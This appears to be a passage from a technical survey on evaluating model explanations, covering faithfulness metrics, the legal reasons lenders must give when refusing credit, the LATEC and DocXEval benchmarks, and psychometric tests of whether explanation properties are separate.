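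Measurement error can't explain the conflict on the loan model, because every number is exact. Someone who prefers sufficiency and someone who prefers comprehensiveness agree on the scores of all sixteen possible applicants, but disagree about what the rationale "income and credit history" means. The rationale is true if it means that these two features are enough for the applicant's score, but mostly false if it means that her score depends on having them, because savings can replace income. It doesn't specify which meaning is intended. An attribution is just as ambiguous, since a reader can take its numbers as predictions of how the score will change, as a ranking, or as a way to pick out the top few features.

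One could reply that claims that can be true or false separately are separate properties, and that the metrics measure different things. Stumpf and colleagues suggested splitting fidelity along these lines, and Shanklin and colleagues cite Tomsett and colleagues, who concluded that several heatmap metrics do not measure the same notion of fidelity. I think the dispute over sufficiency and comprehensiveness is largely about words, because P scores 0 and 0.2 on either view.

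In practice, an evaluator who sees two separate properties will still tend to want good scores on both. If she instead sees one incomplete relation, she first has to decide what the explanation is meant to show. A low comprehensiveness score then doesn't count against an explanation offered only as "enough for approval."

The eight reconstructions are weaker support for the single relation than they may seem. The scheme includes only metrics that judge an explanation by the model's scores, so they were bound to share that standard. Someone who thinks a faithful explanation must follow the model's internal computation rejects that standard. Shanklin and colleagues mention this view as one rival idea of faithfulness, and they limit their conclusion to the kinds of explanation and metric they studied. The argument from ambiguous explanations is better support because it doesn't depend on which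 metrics they included.

But if an explanation has no fixed claim, its provider can choose one after seeing the results. A bank that averaged infidelity only over the removal of postcode could report a perfect 0 for all three attributions in the table. The single-removal attribution doesn't depend on such a selective test, because it correctly predicts what happens when one feature is removed. It can still mislead a loan officer about income, though, and infidelity scores over single removals won't reveal this. A test has to check the claim that people will take from the explanation, and someone has to fix that claim before the test. Shanklin and colleagues propose fixing it by looking at the explanation's form, the rules that govern it and the purposes it serves. They try this out on the letters that American lenders send to applicants they have refused.

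### The duty to give reasons for a refusal

In the United States, two federal laws require a lender that refuses credit to send an adverse action notice, as Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA* explains. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) entitles the applicant to the principal reasons for the refusal. The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) covers decisions that rely on outside information such as a credit report. It requires the lender to list the key factors behind a credit score, but that list does not satisfy the ECOA.

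The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) interprets the ECOA's rules for lenders. According to its *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. This is a loose legal requirement of faithfulness, because the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The rules don't fix the number of reasons, but the CFPB thinks more than four are unlikely to help. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* points out that some reasons are still too vague, such as the lender's internal standards or a failure to reach the qualifying score.

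The CFPB gives two acceptable methods for selecting reasons from a credit score. A lender can choose the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or of all applicants. The lender may also use any other method that produces substantially similar results.

These two methods can produce different notices. For example, an applicant to our bank who has none of the four features scores 0.2, and approval requires more than 0.5. We can treat "income or savings" as one factor worth 0.6 and credit history as another worth 0.2. People who only just pass score 0.8 and have no credit history, so by the first method our applicant falls short only on income or savings. If all sixteen kinds of applicant are equally common, the average applicant gets 0.1 for credit history, so by the second method she falls short on that too. But credit history never changes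 a decision at this bank, because applicants with income or savings pass without it and those with neither fail even with it. The second method would accurately name a factor that the bank scored, but would lead the applicant to improve something that couldn't have got her the loan.

According to Shanklin and colleagues, Congress had two purposes in requiring these notices. A lender that has to give its reasons is less likely to discriminate, and an applicant who knows the reasons can improve her record or correct a mistake in it.

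The CFPB stated in 2022 that the duty to give accurate reasons applies in full to complex algorithms, but it withdrew that guidance in 2025. A new CFPB rule took effect on 21 July 2026. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) describes it as the agency's first statement that the ECOA does not authorize disparate impact claims, which challenge practices that disadvantage a group whatever the lender intended. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026) reports that the rule also makes it harder to claim that a lender discouraged people from borrowing. Neither the withdrawal nor the rule changed the duty to give principal reasons. The notices were mainly meant to deter deliberate discrimination, which remains illegal, so both of their purposes still apply.

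### A bank's procedure for choosing the reasons

In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, Nair, Feng and colleagues at Wells Fargo (2022) propose a way to choose the reasons for a refusal when a machine-learning model makes the decision. Their model estimates the probability p that an applicant will default, and the bank refuses anyone above a threshold. The procedure compares the refused applicant with a reference profile of someone the bank would approve. It scores both by their log-odds of default, ln(p / (1 − p)), and uses Shapley values, with the reference profile as the baseline, to divide the difference between the scores among the factors. The factors with the largest shares become the reasons. Wells Fargo later applied for a patent on the procedure.

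They illustrate it on simulated data for 50,000 credit card customers, with ten predictors and a threshold of 0.25. Their reference is set at the 75th percentile of every predictor and has a default probability of 0.016. The first refused applicant has a default probability of 0.294. The age of her oldest credit product accounts for 59.5% of the difference between the two probabilities, and her credit inquiries over the past 12 months account for 31.2%.

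Several of the ten predictors measure nearly the same thing, so Nair and colleagues also combine them into five groups, which can change the reasons given in the notice. Their second applicant has a default probability of 0.858. For her, the two predictors with the largest shares are the number of accounts at least 30 days past due (31.3%) and the total amount past due (28.9%), so a notice with two reasons would in effect give the same reason twice. After grouping, late payments account for 75.7% and credit age for 30.2%, while her balances count slightly in her favour. The notice would then list late payments and credit age.

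*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) identifies a drawback of grouping. A revolving credit group may have a large share without showing whether the problem was high utilization, a high balance or a low limit. A group's share also does not generally equal the sum of its members' shares. For the second applicant, the separate contributions of the two balance measures add up to −0.173, but their contribution as a group is −0.328.

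To see what the procedure treats as a faithful notice, Shanklin and colleagues rewrite it in terms of their three components. Let N be a notice that names k factors, and let D be a set of factors that the tester changes to the reference's values. The score of the notice is

faithfulness of N = correlation of s(x) − s(x with D replaced) and |N ∩ D| / k

where the second quantity is the fraction of the named factors that are in D. The comparisons are the possible sets D, with the same kind of weights that make Shapley values optimal for infidelity. The assessment records the two quantities as a pair, and the aggregation is their correlation. They prove that this formula ranks notices of equal length exactly as the bank's procedure does. They then ask whether the legal setting justifies two of the choices in it, the reference and the weights, and leave the assessment and aggregation for later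 work.

### Which choices the law supports

A refusal notice explains why the bank refused an applicant instead of approving her, so the reference should be the standard for approval, preferably a profile close to the threshold. The first of the CFPB's two methods uses such a reference, which suits the aim of showing applicants where they fell short. Nair and colleagues allow one but don't use it in their illustration. Their threshold corresponds to log-odds of −1.10. The first applicant is at −0.88, so she missed approval by 0.22. The reference is at −4.12, so the procedure divides up a difference of 3.24, of which only about 7% lies between her and approval.

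I find this persuasive as advice, but the legal support is weaker than Shanklin and colleagues suggest, because the CFPB's second method uses the average of all applicants and has no connection with the threshold. A close reference also isn't always unique. For the loan applicant with none of the four features, the nearest approved profiles are someone with only income and someone with only savings. Using the first as the reference attributes the whole 0.6 difference to income, while using the second attributes it all to savings. Nair and colleagues add that the boundary's position is an estimate, and that a bank may struggle to explain to customers why each has a different reference.

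*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* averages the shares over several references. With equal weights on the two nearest profiles, income and savings get 0.3 each and credit history gets 0, which seems right here. With a single reference who has all four features, credit history would get 0.2. In both cases the shares add up exactly to the difference they divide, but the paper warns that this does not show that the reference was appropriate.

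A harder problem with the weights is how to treat factors that act together. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant whose short credit history and high utilization raise her log-odds of default by 4, but only in combination. Late payments add 3 and inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the joint effect equally, giving 2 each to credit history and utilization, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. But correcting the utilization alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the utilization figure was a clerical error, the notice gives her no reason to check it.

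Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would solve the problem in this case but create one in another. Suppose the bank applies a penalty if either of two factors is bad, and both are. Correcting one of them changes nothing, so neither would appear in the notice, just as the single-removal attribution gives 0 to both income and savings. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the law doesn't settle the question. The notice doesn't have to state how much each factor contributed, so the rules don't require "principal reason" to mean "largest Shapley share". The aim of helping applicants correct their records counts against that reading but doesn't establish a different one.

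In Shanklin and colleagues' example, a bank could avoid the problem by naming all four factors, which is still within the number the CFPB considers helpful. The ranking matters when an applicant has more bad factors than the notice has room for. They take the length of the notice as given, but a bank that chooses to give two reasons is also choosing how faithful the notice is, since it is not allowed to shorten the notice by leaving out a principal reason.

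## The LATEC benchmark: do metrics of one property agree?

On paper, two formulas for correctness can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. To find out how often they do so in practice, researchers have to run many metrics on the same explanations, and software has made that much easier. Quantus, a free library that Anna Hedström and colleagues released in 2022, contains several dozen metrics. A researcher gives it a model and a set of heatmaps and gets scores back. It sorts its metrics into six categories:

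| Quantus category | What the metrics do | Property or kind of test |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | alter features and compare the model's response with the attribution | property: correctness |
| Robustness | alter the input slightly and compare the explanations | property: continuity |
| Complexity | measure how widely the importance is spread | property: compactness, reversed |
| Localisation | compare the heatmap with a marked region | kind of test |
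| Randomisation | randomize the model's weights, or choose another class, and compare the explanations | kind of test |
| Axiomatic | check whether the attribution obeys a mathematical rule | kind of test |

The last three categories describe procedures, and the property they measure varies. A comparison with a marked region can measure coherence or correctness, depending on where the region comes from, as in VXAI's largest group. Randomisation tests give evidence about correctness or contrastivity. One axiomatic test measures completeness by checking whether the attributions add up to the change in the output. A paper that reports one score from each of the six categories has therefore not measured six properties, and several of its scores may measure correctness.

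### Twenty metrics on the same heatmaps

In 2020 Tomsett and colleagues tested heatmap metrics much as psychologists test a questionnaire, checking whether a metric ranked explanation methods the same way from one image to the next and whether different metrics gave the same ranking. Often neither was true, but they tested only a few metrics.

Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) did this on a much larger scale in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*. Their benchmark, LATEC, covers 17 explanation methods and 20 metrics: 11 for correctness, six for continuity and three for compactness. The data are images (photographs, retinal scans and aerial pictures), three-dimensional medical scans, and point clouds, which are sets of points that outline a face or an object. LATEC uses three datasets of each type and three neural networks for each dataset (two convolutional networks and one transformer).

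Three of the 17 methods use a transformer's attention weights, so they apply to only one network in three. Klein and colleagues also did not use the three GradCAM-family methods on point clouds. That leaves 45 pairs of network and method for each image or scan dataset and 36 for each point-cloud dataset. With 20 metrics, this makes 7,560 combinations across all the datasets. The team scored each combination on 50 inputs, for 378,000 scores in total.

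The LATEC researchers made two choices that affect the results. They kept only positive attributions, because attention weights have no sign, so the scores do not reflect how well a method identifies evidence against a class. They also adjusted a metric's settings when its scores barely distinguished the methods. They did this before looking at any rankings, but it means the benchmark could not find that the methods are about equally good on some metrics.

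### Comparing agreement with chance

Klein and colleagues ranked the methods on each metric and measured how much the metrics of one property disagreed about a method's rank. If a metric ranked n methods at random, the variance of a method's rank would be (n² − 1)/12. For 17 methods, the variance would be 24 and the standard deviation 4.9.

The table shows three methods' ranks on the 11 correctness metrics for images, sorted from best to worst. Occlusion covers one region of the image at a time and records how much the model's score falls. LRP attention combines attention weights with relevance scores that it passes backwards through the network.

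| Method | Ranks on the 11 correctness metrics | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 9, 10, 12, 14, 16, 16, 17, 17, 17, 17, 17 | 14.7 | 2.9 |
| Occlusion | 2, 3, 3, 5, 8, 10, 12, 14, 14, 15, 16 | 9.3 | 5.1 |
| LRP attention | 1, 1, 1, 4, 5, 6, 6, 10, 16, 16, 17 | 7.5 | 6.0 |
| Random ranks | | 9.0 | 4.9 |

The metrics mostly rank LIME low on images. Their ranks for Occlusion vary slightly more than random ranks would, and their ranks for LRP attention vary considerably more. A researcher who used only one metric could report LRP attention as the best or the worst of the 17 methods, depending on the metric.

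These ranks combine all the image datasets and networks. To test agreement formally, Klein and colleagues applied Levene's test, which compares the variances of groups of numbers, to each combination of dataset and network separately. They counted the metrics as agreeing if the variance of a method's ranks was significantly smaller than that of random ranks, at a significance level of 0.1.

For images, the metrics agreed in a large majority of cases on Kernel SHAP, Expected Gradients and DeepLIFT SHAP. All three methods are related to Shapley values, but Kernel SHAP ranked near the bottom on most correctness metrics, while the other two ranked near the top. The metrics agreed in only about 27% of cases on Occlusion, ScoreCAM, Input×Gradient (each pixel's value multiplied by its gradient) and DeepLIFT (which compares activity inside the network with its activity on a reference input).

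The 27% figure probably overstates how often metrics of the same property agree. It is an average over the three properties, weighted by their numbers of metrics, so compactness counts for 15%, and the compactness metrics hardly ever disagreed. If they agreed in every case, they contributed 15 of the 27 percentage points, which would mean that the metrics of correctness and continuity agreed in only about 14% of cases. Random rankings would pass the test about 10% of the time at a significance level of 0.1. However, a failed test does not prove that the ranks are random, because it is hard to show a small variance with only six or 11 ranks.

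Klein and colleagues found that no network, dataset or type of data had a substantial effect on the level of disagreement. Their averages are hard to compare when the number of methods differs, because ranks in a shorter list have less room to differ. On the medical scans, the correctness ranks for one convolutional network had an average standard deviation of 3.07, against 4.03 for random rankings of the 14 methods that apply to it. On point clouds, the figure for the PointNet network was lower, at 2.90, but only 11 methods apply to it, and random rankings of 11 methods give 3.16. The metrics therefore agreed less on the point clouds relative to chance.

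### Why correctness metrics disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the definitions, since the formulas test different claims about the model. Klein and colleagues found another cause, which is that a method tends to do well on metrics that work the way it does. Occlusion ranks third on region perturbation, which, like occlusion, replaces whole patches of the image. It ranks only 12th on insertion, 15th on deletion and 16th on pixel flipping, which change the image a few pixels at a time. Occlusion cannot give neighbouring pixels very different numbers, so it is at a disadvantage on a metric that removes pixels in order of importance.

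Metrics that work alike tend to produce similar rankings. Examples are insertion, deletion and pixel flipping, and also faithfulness correlation and faithfulness estimate, which both correlate attribution values with changes in the model's output. If a paper reports good scores on all of the first three metrics, the second and third scores add little evidence.

Metrics designed to correct a flaw in these tests give noticeably different rankings. One of them, ROAD, replaces the removed pixels with noisy estimates so that the network receives a less unnatural image. Klein and colleagues found that metrics of this kind were even negatively correlated with the metrics they were meant to improve on. If unnatural images do distort pixel flipping, a better metric should disagree with it, but someone who went by the majority would dismiss ROAD as the outlier.

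A metric can also disagree with itself when its settings change. Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023), in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*, applied 14 metrics from Quantus to nine explanation methods and three dummy explanations. They used 2,000 photographs from ImageNet with two networks, and 2,000 small images from another dataset, CIFAR-10, with one. They compared rankings by Kendall's τ, which without ties is

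τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

Twelve explanations form 66 pairs, so a τ of 0.9 means about 63 pairs are in the same order under both metrics. Stassin and colleagues treated two metrics as potentially redundant when their τ was above this level.

LATEC ran each correctness metric with four baseline values: black, white, random and uniform. For the metric it calls Selectivity, which removes patches, the rankings under different baselines always correlated above 0.85. For pixel flipping, some pairs of baselines correlated below 0.2. Two different metrics, faithfulness correlation and faithfulness estimate, reached correlations of 0.82 and 0.73 on the ImageNet photographs with a black baseline. So changing a metric's baseline can affect the rankings more than switching to another metric. No two correctness metrics had a significant correlation across all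 the networks and datasets.

This suggests that correctness metrics would agree better if they shared their settings, and there is some evidence for it. In *DocXEval*, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) scored 13 explanation methods on 17 metrics, using models that classify documents, label the fields on forms and receipts, or answer questions about a page. They grouped the input into words and image patches, and used the same groups and baseline values for every explanation method and nearly every metric. To choose the baseline values, they replaced between 10% and 80% of the groups at random and kept the values that harmed performance least, because they reasoned that a larger drop was more likely to come from unnatural inputs.

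Five of the correctness metrics correlated strongly with one another: two forms of incremental deletion, sufficiency, faithfulness estimation and faithfulness correlation. A sixth, sensitivity-n, correlated moderately with the others, at around 0.5 to 0.65. The shared settings may not fully explain the better agreement, because the models and data also differ from those in the other studies.

Shared settings can also favor methods that make nearly the same calculation as the metrics. Saifullah and colleagues found Occlusion the most faithful method overall, whereas in LATEC its average rank for images is slightly below the middle. Occlusion and Feature Ablation, which removes one group at a time, did especially well on faithfulness estimation, a metric that compares each number in the attribution with the fall in the model's output. Feature Ablation's numbers are themselves falls in the output,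 measured with the same groups and baselines. For the same reason, the single-removal attribution for the loan model got a perfect correlation on single deletion, even though it gave income an importance of 0. Occlusion therefore came first partly because its calculation is nearly the same as the metrics'.

Two metrics in DocXEval, infidelity and monotonicity, had no correlation with the other correctness metrics. Saifullah and colleagues found that this was because both metrics varied too little between explanations. Monotonicity is 1 if the model's output changes steadily in one direction as features change in order of importance, and 0 otherwise. The smallest irregularity makes it 0, so nearly every explanation scored 0. Infidelity was almost the same for every method except the two based on attention.

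Stassin and colleagues had already run into this problem with monotonicity. They changed the metric to report the share of steps in the right direction, which let them rank the methods. Two papers that report "monotonicity" may therefore have calculated it differently.

### When compactness metrics agree

The three compactness metrics in LATEC almost always agree. For the medical scans, the average standard deviation of their ranks is about 0.4 to 0.6, depending on the network or dataset. For images, all three rank LRP (layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through the layers) first, Integrated Gradients third and Expected Gradients last.

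The metrics rated GradCAM, its relatives and the attention methods among the least compact, which Klein and colleagues found suspicious. These methods usually highlight one or two connected areas, and their heatmaps look more focused and less noisy than most others. LRP, by contrast, picks out a small number of single pixels.

All three metrics ignore the positions of the pixels. One computes the entropy of the importance values, another computes their Gini index (a measure of inequality), and the third counts the values above a threshold. Suppose a heatmap highlights a solid square of 100 pixels, each with equal importance. Its entropy is ln(100), or 4.61, and remains 4.61 if the same pixels are scattered across the image. A heatmap with 50 scattered pixels of equal importance has an entropy of 3.91, so the entropy metric rates it as more compact than the square, although most people could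 describe the square in a few words and would struggle to describe the 50 dots.

These metrics agree because they start from the same list of values and discard the same information, so their agreement is little evidence that they measure compactness as a reader would understand it. Klein and colleagues recommend new metrics or careful user studies. They base their case on looking at the heatmaps, and did not test whether people find the connected areas easier to understand. The existing metrics would be right for a user who wanted the shortest list of pixels.

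This also affects how we read the trade-off between correctness and compactness that LATEC reports for LRP. LRP highlights so few pixels that it ranks first on compactness but misses important ones, so it does badly on correctness. Klein and colleagues attribute the trade-off partly to the formulas for compactness. A compactness metric that took the pixels' positions into account might not rank LRP first, and the trade-off would then be weaker.

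Stassin and colleagues also found near-perfect agreement between the Gini index and entropy (τ between 0.94 and 1). In DocXEval, the same two metrics and a third correlated only moderately, at around 0.54 to 0.66. So even metrics that share a blind spot may not rank methods the same way when the features are words and patches. A fourth metric in DocXEval, effective complexity, had little or no correlation with the others. It requires running the model on altered inputs, whereas LATEC's metric of the same name only counts the values above a threshold.

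In LATEC's table for the medical scans, three correctness metrics (faithfulness correlation, faithfulness estimate and monotonicity correlation) give each of the 17 methods exactly the same rank. On images, monotonicity correlation ranks the methods quite differently from the other two. The table for the scans also lists six methods in a row with ranks 3 to 8, in order. This looks more like tied or missing scores that a program sorted in list order than like real agreement between the metrics. The average ranks for the scans include all three columns, so they should be treated with caution.

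### Explanations that ought to fail

Metrics can agree for a bad reason, so it helps to test them on explanations whose quality we know in advance. Stassin and colleagues used three dummy explanations that don't use the network at all. One gives every pixel a random number, one is the output of an edge detector, and one is a round blob in the middle of the image. A good correctness metric should rank all three below the real methods.

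No correctness metric did so consistently. Pixel flipping and Selectivity gave the random heatmap a good rank with one of the networks. One version of monotonicity ranked the blob best or worst depending on the dataset.

The random heatmap is the strongest evidence here, because it does not depend on where the subject is. Photographs usually have their subject near the centre, so the blob may cover many of the pixels that the network uses, and an edge detector traces the subject's outline. Either could deserve a middling score by luck. The random heatmap may do well because removing scattered pixels damages the whole image at once, so the network's confidence falls quickly whatever it was relying on.

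The dummies also show that a good score on another property proves little. The blob never changes, so it gets ideal scores on two of the continuity metrics, max-sensitivity and average sensitivity. The edge detector scored among the best methods on the third, the local Lipschitz estimate. Stassin and colleagues consider this a fault, since small changes to an image create new edges.

The edge detector and the blob did badly on the randomization tests, as they should. The random heatmap generally did well, as expected of an explanation that changes every time, but it would fail a consistency test.

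### Mean rank and spread

Researchers often rescale the scores from a few metrics and average them. Klein and colleagues object that some metrics have no upper limit and others are correlations, and that extreme values can dominate an average. They propose a different procedure:

1. Standardise the scores on each metric, and take the median for each combination of dataset and network.
2. Average these medians for each type of data.
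3. Rank the explanation methods on each metric separately.
4. Report each method's mean and median rank over the metrics of a property, together with the standard deviation.

Expected Gradients consistently ranks among the best methods for correctness and continuity under this procedure. It works like Integrated Gradients, but averages over many reference inputs instead of using one. No method ranks high on every property and every type of data, and Expected Gradients ranks last on compactness for images.

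Reporting the standard deviation is a real improvement, because it warns the reader when a mean rank conceals a conflict. It does not reveal what the conflict is about. Here are the ranks of two methods on the six continuity metrics for images:

| Continuity metric | Integrated Gradients | LRP attention |
|---|---|---|
| Local Lipschitz estimate | 1 | 12 |
| Max-sensitivity | 1 | 10 |
| Continuity (shifting the image) | 13 | 15 |
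| Relative input stability | 11 | 4 |
| Relative output stability | 12 | 4 |
| Relative representation stability | 12 | 4 |
| Mean | 8.3 | 8.2 |
| Standard deviation | 5.2 | 4.4 |

Integrated Gradients and LRP attention have almost equal mean ranks but opposite strengths. Integrated Gradients is best on two metrics that measure how much the explanation changes when the input changes slightly. LRP attention does better on the three relative metrics, which compare the change in the explanation with the change in the input, the output or the network's internal values. Someone choosing between them needs the six individual ranks and has to decide which kind of continuity matters.

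The mean also weights every metric equally, and the three relative metrics, which produce similar rankings, make up half of the continuity metrics. If Klein and colleagues had included only one of these three, Integrated Gradients would have had a much better mean rank than LRP attention. Using many metrics, as they recommend, reduces the influence of any single one but does not make the metrics independent.

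Ranks depend on which other methods are in the comparison, and they also treat a tiny gap in scores the same as a large one. Saifullah and colleagues therefore add significance tests and mark the groups of methods that the tests cannot separate. On sparseness, the tests could not distinguish most of the 13 methods, even though their average ranks were far apart.

### Pooling results from different settings

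Agreement between metrics also depends on how researchers combine the results. A study from September 2026 illustrates this with a new metric of correctness. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, judge an explanation by how accurately it lets them reproduce the model's outputs. They convert an explanation into one curve per feature, add up the curves, and compare the result with the model's predictions on new data. The score is

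R² = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt predictions) / (variance of the model's predictions)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1. Always predicting the model's average scores 0, and anything worse is negative.

We can work through the steps on the loan model using partial dependence, which sets one feature to a given value for every applicant and averages the model's scores. Suppose all sixteen kinds of applicant are equally common, so the average score is 0.75. Setting income to 1 for everyone gives an average of 0.9, and setting it to 0 gives 0.6, so income adds or subtracts 0.15. Savings has the same effect, credit history adds or subtracts 0.1, and postcode has no effect. For the applicant with all four features, the rebuilt score is 0.75 + 0.15 + 0.15 + 0.1 = 1.15, while the model's score is 1.0. The rebuilt score is too high or too low by 0.15 for every applicant, so R² is 1 −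 0.0225/0.0775, or 0.71.

Selbæk and Hammer prove that when the features are independent, as they are here, no other sum of one curve per feature can score higher. The missing 0.29 comes from income and savings replacing each other, which separate curves can't express. The score therefore measures only part of correctness. The explanation "income matters only without savings" would be more accurate than the curves, but this version of the metric can't credit it.

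To check that the metric responds to an explanation's content, they shuffled the values along each curve, which keeps the sizes of the effects but attaches them to the wrong feature values. If we swap the two values for income on the loan model, R² falls from 0.71 to −0.45. On 13 real datasets, the average R² fell from 0.80 to −0.42 for SHAP and from 0.70 to −0.65 for partial dependence.

They report that infidelity fails to detect such shuffled explanations, and that entropy and sparseness score damaged explanations better than intact ones. The result for infidelity is a serious criticism because that metric is supposed to measure correctness, but the result for entropy and sparseness isn't, because they measure compactness and a false explanation can be compact.

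Selbæk and Hammer also calculated rank correlations between their score and five established metrics. The correlation with infidelity was 0.12 when they pooled results from different settings and 0.43 within a single setting, which suggests almost no agreement in the pooled results but moderate agreement within the setting.

An example shows how pooling can have this effect. Suppose two banks use the same model, except that the first scores applicants from 0 to 1 and the second from 0 to 10. Infidelity is a squared error, so it is 100 times larger at the second bank. R² is a ratio and doesn't depend on the scale. Each bank tests three explanation methods on its own applicants:

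| Bank and method | Infidelity (low is better) | R² (high is better) |
|---|---|---|
| First bank, A | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| First bank, B | 0.02 | 0.80 |
| First bank, C | 0.03 | 0.70 |
| Second bank, A | 1 | 0.95 |
| Second bank, B | 2 | 0.85 |
| Second bank, C | 3 | 0.75 |

Within each bank, the two metrics rank the methods identically, so their rank correlation is 1. When all six rows are ranked together, infidelity places every explanation from the first bank ahead of every explanation from the second, and the correlation drops to 0.2. It drops only because the banks express their scores in different units.

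Pooling scores from different models can also exaggerate agreement between metrics. If every method explains one bank's simple model well and another bank's complicated model badly, two metrics will correlate strongly across both banks, even if, within each bank, they give different methods the top score.

A bank choosing an explanation method for its own model needs to know how metrics correlate within a single setting. Stassin and colleagues calculated correlations separately for each network and dataset. Saifullah and colleagues combined all their settings but correlated rankings instead of raw scores, which should remove most of the effect of differing scales.

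Averaging over settings can also hide a reversal. On Selbæk and Hammer's score, SHAP beat partial dependence by 0.096 on the 13 real datasets, where features depend on one another. It lost on all five synthetic datasets, where features are independent, by an average of 0.005, as Selbæk and Hammer's theory predicts. An average over all 18 would put SHAP ahead and hide that which method scores higher depends on the data.

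## Testing whether the named properties are separate: two studies borrowed from psychometrics

LATEC tested whether metrics of the same property agree. To show that the properties are separate, those metrics must also agree less with metrics of other properties. If metrics of correctness agreed just as well with metrics of coherence, the list would have two names for one property. Psychologists had the same problem with tests of personality and intelligence. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) proposed a way to check both conditions together.

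Psychometricians treat every test as a combination of a trait, which they want to measure, and a method, which also affects the score. For example, a questionnaire about honesty measures both honesty and people's habit of ticking the flattering answer. They therefore measure several traits by several methods and put all the correlations between the scores in one table.

The figures in this table are invented for illustration. A researcher scores 200 explanations with one metric for each of three properties, and also asks people to rate the same properties. The numbers in brackets are reliabilities, which show how consistent a measure's results are when it is repeated.

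| | Compactness, computed | Coherence, computed | Contrastivity, computed | Compactness, rated | Coherence, rated | Contrastivity, rated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compactness, computed | (0.95) | | | | | |
| Coherence, computed | 0.20 | (0.92) | | | | |
| Contrastivity, computed | 0.15 | 0.55 | (0.90) | | | |
| Compactness, rated | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.15 | (0.85) | | |
| Coherence, rated | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.30 | (0.80) | |
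| Contrastivity, rated | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.65 | (0.80) |

Campbell and Fiske set four conditions. The first concerns convergent validity and the other three discriminant validity.

1. Two methods of measuring one trait should agree well above zero.
2. They should agree more than measures that share neither trait nor method.
3. They should also agree more than measures of different traits by the same method.
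4. The traits should correlate in the same pattern whichever method the researcher uses.

Compactness passes the first three. Its metric and its ratings correlate at 0.60, and its correlations with other properties are all 0.35 or lower. Coherence fails because its ratings correlate more strongly with the contrastivity metric (0.45) than with the coherence metric (0.40). These data give no reason to think that coherence and contrastivity are separate properties.

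A test can therefore fail because it correlates too highly with another test. The classic case is a test of "social intelligence" that R. L. Thorndike examined in 1936. Three of its subtests had an average correlation of 0.28 with one another and 0.33 with different kinds of subtest from an ordinary test of mental alertness, so there was no sign of a separate social intelligence.

Most of the psychological tests that Campbell and Fiske looked at did badly on the third condition. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but the ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. A researcher who had only the ratings could not have known whether courteous children were honest or whether classmates gave the children they liked high ratings on everything.

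### Concepts inside a language model

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation Metrics*, applied the table to metrics for computer-written text. Li, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, then applied it to explanations of language models.

A concept-based explanation describes a pattern the model has learned and uses across many inputs, whereas a feature attribution explains one output. Li and colleagues define a concept as a function that takes the model's internal numbers at one point in a text and returns how active the concept is there. One of their concepts was most active on words such as "north", "eastern" and "South", so a person might call it "compass directions".

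They measured faithfulness (correctness) by changing a concept inside the model and recording how much the output changed. One kind of change removes the concept. If h is the list of internal numbers and v is the direction that represents the concept, then

h without the concept = h − ((v · h) / (v · v)) × v

For h = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0), the result is (0, 4), so the concept's activity falls from 3 to 0 and the rest stays the same. The other kind of change adds a tiny amount of the concept. Li and colleagues measured the effect of each change on the model's error, its whole distribution of predicted words, its score for the word it had predicted, and its score for the correct word. They left out one of the eight combinations of change and measure because it was too slow.

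Readability is how easily people can understand a concept. The closest property on the Co-12 list is covariate complexity. Li and colleagues collected the input words most closely tied to the concept's activity and the output words that the concept makes the model most likely to produce. They calculated how similar the words in each set were, either from how often the words occur together or from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words. They also tested an existing score in which GPT-4 describes a concept from a few sample texts and then predicts, from the description alone, where the concept will be active.

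This gave seven measures of each property. Li and colleagues tested them on 200 concepts, half of them single neurons and half from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates the language model's activity into more distinct concepts. The main results are for the middle layer of Pythia-70M, a very small language model. Results were similar for other layers and for GPT-2 small, another small model.

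Li and colleagues first checked reliability and required at least 0.9. The GPT-4 score failed because it varied between runs. For the other measures, they checked whether different subsets of the text gave consistent scores, using Cronbach's alpha:

α = J / (J − 1) × (1 − sum of the subsets' variances / variance of their total)

Here J is the number of subsets. Alpha is 1 if the subsets agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. The effect of a tiny addition on the model's error also failed, as did both measures based on words occurring together. The standard is less strict than it sounds, because with ten subsets of equal variance, alpha reaches 0.9 once the subsets correlate with one another at about 0.47.

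Three people also rated the readability of every concept from 1 to 5, separately for the input and output sides. The table gives the rank correlation between their ratings and five of the computed measures:

| Measure | Input ratings | Output ratings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 score | 0.67 | 0.12 |
| Input words, angle between embeddings | 0.70 | 0.24 |
| Input words, distance between embeddings | 0.26 | 0.16 |
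| Output words, distance between embeddings | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Output words, angle between embeddings | 0.23 | 0.80 |

Li and colleagues recommend the angle measures as a cheap substitute for human ratings in large evaluations. The distance measure for input words is reliable, but it barely correlates with human ratings of readability. The angle measure for input words has only a slight advantage over GPT-4, and GPT-4 does better on Pearson correlation (0.70 against 0.68).

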